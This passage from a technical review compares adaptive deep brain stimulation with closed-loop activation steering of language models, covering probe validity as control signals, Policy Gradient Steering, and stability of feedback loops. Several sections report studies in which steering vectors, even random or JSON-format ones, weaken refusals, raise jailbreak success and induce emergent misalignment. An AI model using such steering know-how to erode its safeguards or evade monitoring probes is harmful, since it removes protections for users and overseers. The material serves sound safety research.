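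Bocci, Prenassi and colleagues (2021), in *Eight-hours conventional versus adaptive deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, followed eight patients through ordinary activities during eight hours of continuous stimulation and eight hours of adaptive stimulation. In adaptive mode, the device varied the voltage in proportion to beta power instead of using a threshold, staying between the lowest voltage that helped the patient and the highest that caused no side effects. Movement scores improved from baseline by 47% with adaptive stimulation and 33% with continuous stimulation. One neurologist, who did not know which mode was in use, scored all the tests. Much of the difference was in rigidity, while tremor and slowness of the arms did not differ significantly. Adaptive stimulation also used 43% less energy in the six patients with usable measurements. Every patient had continuous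 stimulation on the first day and adaptive on the second, so recovery from surgery or familiarity with the tests could explain part of the improvement.

Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) tested a different signal in four men in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*. Stimulation can lock some of the brain's faster gamma activity to its own rhythm, often at half the stimulation frequency. This locked activity tracked the effects of medication more accurately than beta power did. In a blinded trial, each man tried adaptive and conventional stimulation in random order. Adaptive stimulation reduced the time spent with the most bothersome symptom without worsening other symptoms. Oehrn said in Live Science's *Real-time brain stimulation slashes Parkinson's symptoms by half in trial* that the reduction was half. The effect is large, but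 four patients are too few to show how often this signal would work.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the only large trial, ADAPT-PD, which enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Those who tolerated both the single-threshold and dual-threshold modes spent 30 days at home in each, without knowing which was active. The main outcome was the number of hours per day, recorded in patients' diaries, when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome involuntary movements. A mode succeeded if at least half the patients kept their loss of these hours within a set limit. Using a limit of two hours a day, which the researchers added after the trial was designed, 91% of patients did so in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode.

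This result shows only that adaptive stimulation was rarely much worse than continuous stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that with dual thresholds, 22 patients had more good hours than on continuous stimulation and 13 had fewer. With a single threshold, 13 had more and 16 had fewer. The average gain with dual thresholds was 1.4 hours a day, but patients knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, so their expectations may have influenced the diaries. About a third of the enrolled patients dropped out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their signal was too poor. The results therefore describe people in whom beta power was usable.

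About 45% of patients preferred an adaptive mode even though their diaries showed fewer good hours. They may have valued something the diary does not record, such as steadier days. Similarly, in a smaller home study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), eight patients who knew their mode reported better overall well-being on dual-threshold stimulation, but the improvement in movement was not statistically significant.

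Controllers can also measure signals other than average beta power. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026), a controller that followed the length of beta bursts reduced freezing, the sudden inability to step forward, about as much as continuous stimulation did. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (2026) describes a randomised trial of stimulation that rises as the opposite leg swings forward. The researchers compared it with the reverse pattern and with each patient's usual settings. Tuning the signal took an average of 6.4 visits per patient, each lasting about five hours.

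In these trials, the choice of control rule seems to matter less than one might expect. The two threshold modes gave similar results in ADAPT-PD despite their very different speeds, and patients with tremor did not do worse in recent trials. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that some shared factor may matter more than the algorithm. One candidate is the range of doses. Clinicians usually restrict the device to amplitudes that already work for the patient, so a wrong reading often makes the dose slightly worse rather than harmful. An activation controller without such limits would depend much more on the accuracy of its signal.

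### What else moves the signal

Beta power changes for several reasons besides the severity of the disease. It falls before and during voluntary movement, so Little and Brown worried that a device would withdraw stimulation just as a patient tried to walk. This has mostly not happened in patients, and Meidahl and colleagues suggest that slow, impaired movement leaves enough beta activity to keep triggering stimulation. However, *A framework for translational therapy development in deep brain stimulation* reports that in a monkey with a Parkinson-like condition, adaptive stimulation eased rigidity but not slowness in reaching, perhaps because reaching lowered beta power. Meidahl and colleagues add that continuous stimulation did not change the monkey's reaching speed either, so the drop in beta power may not have been the cause.

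A dose of levodopa eases symptoms and lowers beta power, the signal the controller measures, so a controller that then reduces stimulation is responding correctly. Thresholds are hard to set because a level that suits a patient before a dose may be too high afterwards. Beta power also drifts over months, so clinicians have to review the settings periodically.

Beta power also changes during sleep. It falls in deep sleep, but in dreaming sleep it can equal or exceed its waking level, even though the patient isn't trying to move. The same reading can therefore require different doses at different times of day.

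Finally, the stimulator can interfere with its own sensor, because switching the pulses on or off can leave an electrical trace in the beta band. Little and colleagues found that in a few cases this trace was large enough to trigger the next burst, which left the device on almost continuously. They considered this safe, because it amounts to ordinary continuous stimulation, but the device was no longer responding to the patient. Lowering the voltage or raising the threshold solved the problem.

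### What a control signal needs

Little and Brown wanted a signal that was specific to the patient's condition, reliable in different situations, nearly instantaneous and easy to compute. Activation probes meet the last two requirements, since a simple probe needs only a small calculation on activations the model has already produced. Whether a probe is suitable for control depends on five harder requirements. It should track the outcome, respond to the intervention, lie on the causal path to the outcome, stay valid during the intervention, and vary little for other reasons.

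Developers usually test whether a probe tracks the outcome by comparing prompts, much as the early studies of beta power compared patients. But a probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones very well might still not detect whether a particular reply is becoming more harmful. To check this, a developer could have people rate partial replies and compare the ratings with the probe's readings at the same tokens. Whether the probe tracks the outcome may also depend on the task, as it did for the critic in Cho and colleagues' Gemma controller.

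For a probe to respond to the intervention, it has to read activations that the edit can affect. A reading taken before the reply begins, as in Hegazy and colleagues' controller, cannot respond. However, a probe can also respond too directly. Suppose that a probe computes w·x, the projection of activation x onto a direction w, and the controller adds αr to the same activation. The new reading is

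w·(x + αr) = w·x + α(w·r)

If w and r are the same unit vector, the reading rises by exactly α whatever the model does next. The probe then measures the controller's edit, much as a self-triggering brain stimulator records its own pulses. The developer can avoid this by placing the probe in a later layer, where the reading depends on how the model has processed the edit. The developer can also subtract the known edit before taking the reading, which is much easier than removing stimulation pulses from a brain recording.

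How a controller uses a signal determines whether the signal has to be on the causal path. Meidahl and colleagues accept beta activity as an indirect marker because conventional high-frequency stimulation doesn't target it specifically. The evidence that beta activity causes symptoms is modest. In studies that Little and Brown collected, stimulation at 5 or 20 cycles a second slowed patients' finger tapping by 6% to 12%. Total beta power also combines long bursts, which tend to be more common in patients who move worse, with short bursts, which tend to be more common in patients who move better. Adaptive stimulation mainly shortens the long bursts, which may be part of why it works.

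A controller can use a probe to decide when to apply a steering vector that its developers have tested separately. If the controller instead pushes activations along the probe's own direction, that direction must affect the model's behaviour. A probe can detect information that later layers never use, and changing that information will not change the behaviour. Developers can test this directly by moving the activation along the probe's direction and measuring the resulting behaviour.

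A probe trained only on unsteered replies, like Kong and colleagues' value function, may also become less accurate when the model is steered. Developers can test for this by collecting replies at several steering strengths and having people or an independent classifier label them. They should measure the probe's accuracy at each strength separately, because a single average could hide a failure at the strongest setting.

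Finally, the signal should vary little for unrelated reasons. For a language model, the equivalents of movement and sleep might be the conversation's language, topic or length, or the format of the reply. A developer can test for these effects by keeping the outcome fixed and changing one feature at a time, for instance by translating the same harmless request into ten languages.

### A direction that describes a choice without controlling it

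*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) gives a simple example of how the causal requirement can fail. The researchers trained a small network to move through a grid from a start square to a goal, by either an upper or a lower route. The network saw only its current position and chose a direction. It learned to reach the goal but was never taught to prefer a route, and without steering it took the upper one 43% of the time. The researchers then froze the network and tried to steer it towards either route by changing its activations.

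One method, contrastive activation addition, took the difference in mean activations between successful runs along the desired route and successful runs along the other. A second, K-Steer, trained a probe (a classifier) to recognise the route from the activations, then moved the activations in the direction that changed the probe's prediction. A third, COAST, compared the two sets of activations in a more elaborate way.

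| Method | Probability of upper route when steering up | Probability of lower route when steering down |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random direction | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning the network's weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The three existing methods did about as well as a random direction because the network has no memory. At the start square, its activation h is the same whether it is about to go up or down, so the contrast at the moment of choice is h − h = 0. The activations differ only once the network is in different squares. Averaging over whole runs therefore produces a direction that describes which route the network has already taken, and adding that direction at the start square does not make the network take that route.

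Policy Gradient Steering (PGS) asks how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of each action the network took. It then gives more weight to actions that led to higher rewards. The steering vector is

v = average of ρ(G − b)·∇ₕ log π(a|o)

Here π(a|o) is the probability of action a given observation o, and ∇ₕ log π(a|o) is the direction in activation space that raises that probability fastest. G is the total reward from that decision onwards, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. The factor ρ corrects for data collected from a different policy and equals one when the network generated its own data.

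Suppose one run goes up and earns +1, another goes down and earns −1, and b is zero. At the start square, the two runs contribute ∇ₕ log π(up) − ∇ₕ log π(down). The gradients differ even though the activation is the same in both runs, so their difference gives a direction that favours going up. With one example of each route, PGS raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82.

PGS sets the strength of the vector through KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered network's action probabilities have moved from the original ones. For small changes, adding αv produces a divergence of about ½α²·vᵀFv, where the Fisher matrix F measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to changes in the activations. For a permitted divergence ε, the strength is

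α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

For example, if ε is 0.1 and vᵀFv is 0.8, α is 0.5. This estimate was accurate in the gridworld, where a target of 0.1 gave a measured divergence of 0.097.

The finished vector is fixed, so the network receives the same push in every square. At the start, the probability of moving up rose from 0.42 to 0.73, as intended. In the top right corner, where the network must move down to reach the goal, the probability of moving down fell from 0.93 to 0.75. The average path became slightly longer as a result.

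Poupart and colleagues also tested PGS on a chess network trained to predict human players' moves. They made one vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. One vector raised the typical probability of the correct move on its own tactic by a factor of about 1.5, and all three together raised it by a factor of about 2.2. Limits on individual interventions do not automatically limit their combined effect. Each vector had a KL limit of 0.1, but the combination reached 0.69, more than twice the sum of the three limits.

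The results in simulated football were less consistent. A vector meant to increase completed passes raised one team's passes from 6 to about 30 per match, while fine-tuning with the same KL limit left them at 5. For another team, a vector meant to do the same, made from that team's own matches, cut completed passes from 70 to 28. Each average covers only five matches, but the results show that a method that assigns credit to actions can still produce the wrong behaviour. Poupart and colleagues conclude that choosing the data is a central difficulty in steering teams.

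The gridworld failure does not carry over directly to language models, whose activations contain information about all the preceding text. Harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations before the model starts its reply, so contrasting them can reveal a direction that matters for the decision. The problem could return when a developer compares good and bad replies to the same prompt. If the model generates both by random sampling, its activations are identical until the first word that differs. Any contrast comes from that word onward, and may describe a reply that is already going wrong more than the choice that sent it wrong. Such data can still be useful, since Kong and colleagues' method improved replies after training on several samples per prompt. But a direction that separates the replies may not change the decision, so a developer should test whether it does.

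### Signals for monitoring and signals for control

A developer can use a probe as a monitor if it recognises reliably enough that a reply has become harmful, even if the activations it reads are a result of the model's decision and don't influence it. In the gridworld, an observer could have used a classifier that recognised the route from later squares to predict where the network was going, but the classifier was useless for changing the route.

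A signal used for control must meet more requirements than one used only for monitoring, because the controller acts on it repeatedly. Its readings must remain accurate while the intervention changes the system, and if the controller pushes on the signal directly, the signal must also influence the outcome. Otherwise the controller may improve the reading without improving the condition that the reading represents. High accuracy on unsteered text is therefore good evidence that a probe will work as a monitor but weak evidence that it will work in a control loop.

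Using several signals can catch symptoms or failures that one signal misses. Meidahl and colleagues propose combining beta power with a motion sensor that detects tremor. Stimulation would start when either signal crossed its threshold and stop only when both had fallen back. This would catch tremors that beta power missed, but it would also add false triggers. If each signal were wrongly above its threshold 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, at least one would be wrong 9.75% of the time. Meidahl and colleagues therefore ask whether an extra signal adds new information and whether the device can measure it reliably.

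For a language model, a second probe trained on the same examples and layer would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first. A classifier that reads the finished text, a check of whether the task succeeded, or a person's rating would provide more independent information. The developer should keep at least one of these signals out of both the controller's training and its run-time loop, and use it to detect when the probe's reading no longer matches the real outcome.

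Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend continuous stimulation for patients who have no reliable control signal. Similarly, a developer whose probe fails the tests for control can use fixed steering or no steering, and keep the probe as a monitor.

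## What else changes when activations are changed?

A controller with a good signal can still do harm, because its intervention may affect more than the signal measures. Doctors who use brain stimulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The evidence from language models is newer, but much of it is easier to interpret because researchers compared the steered model directly with the unsteered one.

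### Side effects of brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease can cause slurred speech, unsteady walking, involuntary movements, changes in mood, and impulsive behaviour such as gambling. *Directions of Deep Brain Stimulation for Epilepsy and Parkinson's Disease* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 50% of patients can experience side effects from stimulation. This is an upper figure for all side effects combined, so it does not show how common any particular one is.

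Some side effects occur because current spreads beyond its target. Each contact on a standard electrode produces a roughly spherical electric field, but the usual target, the subthalamic nucleus, is a small lens-shaped cluster of cells. Nerve fibres that control the face and limb muscles run beside it. If the field reaches them, the patient's speech may slur or a muscle may contract. Newer electrodes have segmented contacts, which let the clinician direct the field away from these fibres. According to Wu and colleagues, this widens the margin between relieving symptoms and causing side effects.

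Deep brain stimulation can have side effects that more precise placement cannot prevent, because they arise inside the target. The subthalamic nucleus belongs to circuits for decisions and emotions as well as movement, so stimulating it can change a patient's mood or self-control. Stimulation can also make movement worse, because it alters healthy activity too.

A motor score can miss much of this. The motor part of the standard rating scale for Parkinson's disease adds up 33 scores of 0 to 4 points each, and only one of them is for speech. If a patient's tremor and rigidity improve by 20 points and speech worsens by 2, the total still improves by 18. The total does not include mood or gambling. Patients may not report these changes, since someone who has become impulsive may feel well. Relatives are sometimes the first to notice. Parkinson's disease can itself cause depression and anxiety,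 so a doctor may blame the disease for an effect of the stimulator. An adaptive stimulator that follows beta power would not detect these changes either.

### Why an edit affects other behaviour

An activation edit changes exactly the numbers the developer chose. It can still have unintended effects because the directions that represent different concepts overlap.

Some overlap between features is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers, so at most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to one another. The sparse autoencoder that Cho and colleagues used has about 16,000 features in the same space. Adding one feature therefore also moves the activation along many others, usually by a small amount.

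Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's later layers compute a score w·h from the activation h for how harmful a request is, and that the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold of 5. Adding a vector v at strength α changes the score by α(w·v), so if w·v is −0.2, a strength of 10 lowers every score by 2. The model still refuses a blatantly harmful request whose score falls from 9 to 7, but it complies with a less obvious one whose score falls from 6 to 4. A test that contains only blatantly harmful requests would not detect this change in refusals.

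Later layers use the same activation for many purposes. A direction that affects the tone of a reply in one layer may affect whether the model refuses in another. Attention also carries the altered information to later tokens.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap predicts side effects. They chose traits that were not explicitly about refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and made vectors for them. They added the vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often each model complied with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. On plain requests, the compliance rate usually moved by less than 15 percentage points. The effects were much larger when the requests included a simple jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals), with some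 vectors raising the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowering it by as much as 50.

A trait's name was a poor guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models more compliant, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them refuse more. A steering vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction was a better guide. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of the six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on jailbreaks, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

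For the largest model, Qwen 32B, the fitted line implies that a 0.1 decrease in similarity adds about 19 percentage points to jailbreak success for each unit of steering strength. Even a small overlap can therefore have a large effect. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the effect on jailbreaks shrank, which is good evidence that the overlap causes at least part of the change.

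### Random directions and harmless goals

Even a random direction can weaken refusal when added to a model's activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this on models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. The conference version of their paper, *The Rogue Scalpel*, reports that the probability of harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The first version reported 2% to 27%. SAE features for harmless concepts had a comparable effect.

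The edits in these experiments were large. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the average activation at the same layer, so many edits were bigger than the activation they altered. Very strong edits also made replies incoherent, and the researchers counted those replies as safe. The compliance rates therefore count only readable replies as compliant and don't measure the damage to the model's language.

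The paper's first version also reports that edits to early and middle layers weakened refusal far more than edits to late layers. The SAE features that most weakened refusal generalised poorly across prompts, so a developer who checks a feature on a few harmful requests could easily miss the requests it affects.

Random edits do not always weaken refusal. When Cho and colleagues added randomly chosen SAE features to Gemma as a baseline for their controller, the refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 41.5% to 45.4%. The unsteered rate varied by about nine points between runs, so this may not be a real increase, but there is no evidence of a decrease. The two experiments used different models, doses and ways of judging replies, so both results can be right.

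Many developers would like a vector that makes a model more helpful. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two such vectors from harmless data and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. One vector made the models more compliant, and the other made them answer in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read.

Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. Both also made all three models comply more often with the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. The tradeoff was worst in Llama-3, where the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% and raised compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%.

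That result is not very surprising, since the compliance vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The JSON vector is more worrying because it has no obvious connection with safety, yet it raised Llama-2's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak method succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama-2, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. The simulated attackers controlled only the prompts, not the steering.

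Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect to the first few words of the reply. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens by agreeing, or with the start of a JSON structure, usually goes on to answer. Consistent with this, KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models was highest over the first few tokens and then settled at a lower level.

In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, about 60% of harmful prompts moved to the harmless side under either vector. This is weaker evidence, because the plotting method, t-SNE, does not preserve distances reliably. In preliminary tests, adding harmful prompts to the data used to build the compliance vector reduced the damage and kept most of the benefit. Developers can therefore prevent some side effects if they anticipate them.

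### Damage that ordinary tests miss

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) shows how checking a steered model before release can give false reassurance. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. To protect the models' safeguards, they included harmful requests with proper refusals in the data for the steering vectors. They then tested the models on harmful requests, some plain and some with jailbreak text added.

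The table gives their results for the difference-in-means method, before and after steering.

| Model | Complies with harmless requests that look harmful | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to harmful requests with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
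| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

A developer who looked only at the first two columns of results would conclude that steering had worked with little or no loss in three of the four models. The models also mostly kept their fluency, general knowledge and mathematical ability. But the last column shows a substantial loss in every model. Goyal and Daumé also tested four other steering methods, and safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

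One of those methods makes the steering vector perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusal. It preserved refusal of plain harmful requests well, but safety under jailbreaks fell by 9 to 25 points. Removing the overlap with one refusal direction, as Li and colleagues did, therefore does not fully prevent the loss of safety. The activations suggest that this is because jailbreak text moves a harmful request close to the region that harmless requests occupy, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer the disguised harmful one.

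Steering behaviors other than refusal can have side effects too. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. This worked, and the models still answered correctly when the prompt contained no extra information, but they became more likely to be misled by irrelevant information.

Broader tests reveal more side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, aiming to suppress refusal, reduce false statements or reduce bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety, most of which the intervention was not meant to affect.

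Social behaviour, which includes flattery and needlessly prolonging conversations, was the most vulnerable, with scores falling by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering against false statements shifted the models' political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another, so a developer could not have predicted the direction from the vector's purpose.

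Siu and colleagues summarise the side effects of an intervention as

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

over all the datasets outside the target. Squaring prevents gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another. The average can still hide a serious local failure. If one dataset out of ten changes by 30 percentage points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is √(0.09/10), or about 9.5 points. The researchers therefore also publish the results for each dataset.

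Their standard procedure had already discarded any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions (a KL divergence above 0.1). This filter helps catch general damage, but it measures only one token per prompt, and ordinary instructions rarely involve politics or moral dilemmas.

An intervention can improve its target score mainly by suppressing unrelated outputs. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, a difference that did not show in an overall score. A proposed but unconfirmed explanation is that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, which increases the overlap between behaviours.

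### A narrow vector with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on examples of one narrow fault, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can transfer the effect to a model that has not had that training.

Researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure answers to 6,000 programming requests. They then gave the requests to both the copy and the original, and averaged the difference between their activations. Adding this average to the original model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests in all 16 categories they tested, although the average came entirely from programming requests. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the share of replies that were both harmful and coherent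 rose from 0% to 23.3%, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned copy.

A vector made in the same way from secure code produced no harmful replies, and nearly all the replies were still coherent. The harm therefore came from what the earlier vector contained, not just from adding a vector of this kind. Vectors made from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice also made the model more harmful.

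The effect depended strongly on the vector's strength. In a separate series of tests on the first 16 layers, 0.3% of replies were both harmful and coherent at a strength of 1, and 37.4% were at 2.5. The figure then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5 because fewer replies were coherent (20% at 3 and about 1% at 5), not because the model had become safe again. A developer who tested this vector only at strengths of 1 and 5 would have found almost no coherent harmful replies and missed the peak between them.

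In a comparison of four groups of layers in a 64-layer model, editing layers 22 to 25 gave the highest rate, 33.6%. Editing only layers 24 and 25 gave 0.3%, but this also halved the number of edited layers. The rate in the main experiment was 23.3% for what appears to be the same setting that gave 33.6%, so smaller differences between layers could be noise.

All six models that Cao and colleagues tested became more harmful, but by very different amounts. The harmfulness rate on StrongREJECT was 11.2% in Gemma3-12B and 57.5% in Qwen2.5-32B. A safety result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when their vectors are made the same way.

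These experiments started from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on bad examples, so they do not show that a vector from good data would cause the same harm. Both test sets also consist of harmful requests, so the results show only that the model stopped refusing such requests across many subjects. Earlier work on emergent misalignment used open-ended questions and found a broader change in the model's views.

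### Steering only when it is needed

Many of these side effects arise because a fixed vector acts on every prompt, including those that need no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, reduce this cost with a method called DSAS. It adds a gate to an existing steering method, and the gate decides how much steering each token receives. If t is the original activation and T(t) the fully steered one, the model continues with

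(1 − g)·t + g·T(t)

The gate g is a number between zero and one. It comes from a simple classifier at each layer, which the researchers trained to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. A token that looks neutral gets a value near zero, so its activations stay almost unchanged.

In one demonstration, researchers steered a model away from mentioning bananas, then gave it the opening of an unrelated story about an old man in a forest. With an ordinary steering vector, the model abandoned the story and began writing about computer code, but with the gate it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

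The main test was to reduce toxic text without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. The table shows the toxicity scores for contrastive activation addition within those limits.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | Fixed vector with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
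| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

DSAS removed more toxicity with its gate than without it, and MMLU accuracy was almost the same either way. It also compared well with three earlier methods that steer conditionally.

In another version, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gate and the steering together. The training penalizes changes to the activations of neutral text, which directly discourages one kind of side effect. The reward for Cho and colleagues' controller has no such penalty.

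A gate can protect only the prompts it classifies correctly. If a developer used one to apply a compliance vector only to harmless requests, Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that it would also apply the vector to some jailbreaks, because their activations resemble those of harmless requests. The main DSAS experiments measured toxicity, fluency and general abilities, so they do not establish whether safeguards hold up under attack. Steering less often also does not reduce the side effects on prompts that are still steered.

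### From fixed vectors to learned controllers

Most of these findings concern fixed vectors, which do not respond to the model's activations. Li et al., Korznikov et al., Goyal et al. and Cao et al. all added such vectors, and *SteeringSafety* mainly tested fixed directions. DSAS does respond to the model's activations, but it learns from labelled examples or a comparison of activations, without a reward. Applying these results to reward-trained controllers therefore takes some extrapolation.

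One result suggests that adjusting a change to the model's current activations does not stop it from making the model less safe. Xiong and colleagues tested a JSON method that measures how far each activation h already points in the JSON direction and adds only the shortfall. If u is the JSON direction, with length one, and z̄ is the target, the strength is c = z̄ − h·u. This rule avoids pushing past the target, but it regulates only JSON formatting, and the models still became less safe.

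Cho and colleagues directly tested reward-trained controllers on tasks they had not been trained on, using each controller at the layer where it had learned to act.

| Training task | Test task | Accuracy with the controller | Change from no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GSM8K | 31.0% | −10.3 points |
| GSM8K | MMLU | 52.2% | +0.2 points |
| BBQ | MMLU | 53.6% | +1.5 points |
| HarmBench | XSTest | 86.4% | +1.3 points |

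The controller trained on MMLU exam questions made the model much worse at mathematics, but the one trained on mathematics did not reduce its performance on exam questions. Cho and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some of the model's internal mechanisms and that interference runs mainly in one direction. The difference in answer format could also explain the result, because the MMLU controller mainly corrected the format of one-letter answers, and pushing the model towards a short answer at every token of a long solution could interrupt its reasoning.

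The size of the loss is uncertain. The table implies that Gemma scored 41.3% on GSM8K without steering, but its score in the main experiment was 54.6%. Cho and colleagues say the comparison uses the training task's layer, but the choice of layer should not affect the score without steering, so some other setting probably differed as well.

These tests also covered only a few pairs of tasks. No controller trained on mathematics or exam questions was tested on harmful requests, which would be the closest equivalent to the JSON experiment.

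There are two reasons to expect learned controllers to do worse than fixed vectors. First, a developer can compare one vector with the refusal direction before release, as Li and colleagues did, but with Cho and colleagues' controller they would have to check sequences of edits as well as single features. Second, training on reward favours any feature that raises the score, even one that overlaps with refusal.

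A learned controller can also do better if its reward includes the behaviors that steering might harm. The reward for Babu and colleagues' robot controller included completing the task, and task success stayed slightly above the unsteered level. The same approach could protect a language model's refusals. For example, a controller for mathematics could also be trained on harmful requests and rewarded when the model still refuses them. Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that these requests should include jailbreaks, since training on plain harmful requests did not protect the models against disguised ones.

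## When does the feedback loop become unstable?

A closed-loop controller can become unstable because each edit changes the readings that determine later edits. If the controller responds too strongly or too late, its own corrections can become the main disturbance. A fixed steering vector can also have side effects, but it avoids this further risk because it doesn't react to them.

Engineers call a loop stable if the controlled system stays within bounds and settles again after a disturbance. A stable loop can still perform badly. It may overshoot (pass the target before coming back), oscillate (swing repeatedly above and below the target), or settle short of the target, leaving a steady-state error.

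### A loop with one number

Suppose a controller regulates a single number x that follows the rule

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5u(t)

where u is the controller's input. Left alone, x loses a tenth of its value at each step. The simplest controller is proportional: it sets u = K(r − x), where r is the target and K is the gain. Substituting this gives

x(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5K)·x(t) + 0.5Kr

Each step multiplies the distance from the settling point by 0.9 − 0.5K, so the loop is stable for positive gains K below 3.8. In the table, x starts at 0 and the target is 10.

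| Step | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 1, reading one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.2 | −4.4 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| Settles at | 8.3 | 9.4 | Never | 8.3 |

At a gain of K = 1, x settles smoothly but reaches only 83% of its target of 10. It falls short because holding x at 10 would take a constant input of 2, and a proportional controller gives no input when the error is zero. A higher gain narrows the gap but causes oscillation, and at K = 4 each swing is larger than the last.

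Delay lowers the gain at which the loop becomes unstable. If the reading arrives one step late, the distance d from the settling point follows d(t+1) = 0.9d(t) − 0.5K·d(t−1), and the limit on the gain K falls from 3.8 to 2. A loop with a gain of 3, which would settle without the delay, diverges. Averaging a probe's output over several tokens to reduce noise also delays the reading, so a developer who does this may have to lower the gain.

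The rule-based controller for the robot arm was a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The integral term sums past errors and keeps growing while any error remains, so it can supply the constant input that holds x at the target. In the example with K = 1 and no delay, an integral gain of 0.1 brings x to 9.7 by the fifth step and then to 10. With an integral gain of 0.5, x climbs to 13.9 before settling at 10. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and can damp this overshoot, but it also amplifies noise because a noisy reading changes sharply from one step to the next.

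The integral term can also cause windup, in which the sum of errors keeps growing while the input is at its limit. Suppose the input in the example cannot exceed 1, so x can never rise above 5. With a target of 10 and an integral gain of 0.1, the sum of errors reaches about 550 after 100 steps. If an operator then lowers the target to 3, the controller keeps the input at 1 for about 260 more steps, until the sum has fallen far enough, instead of backing off at once. The usual remedy is to stop adding to the sum while the input is at its limit. Babu and colleagues' rule-based robot controller could have this problem, since it caps its output and aims for a height that the unsteered arm never reached.

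### PID control across layers

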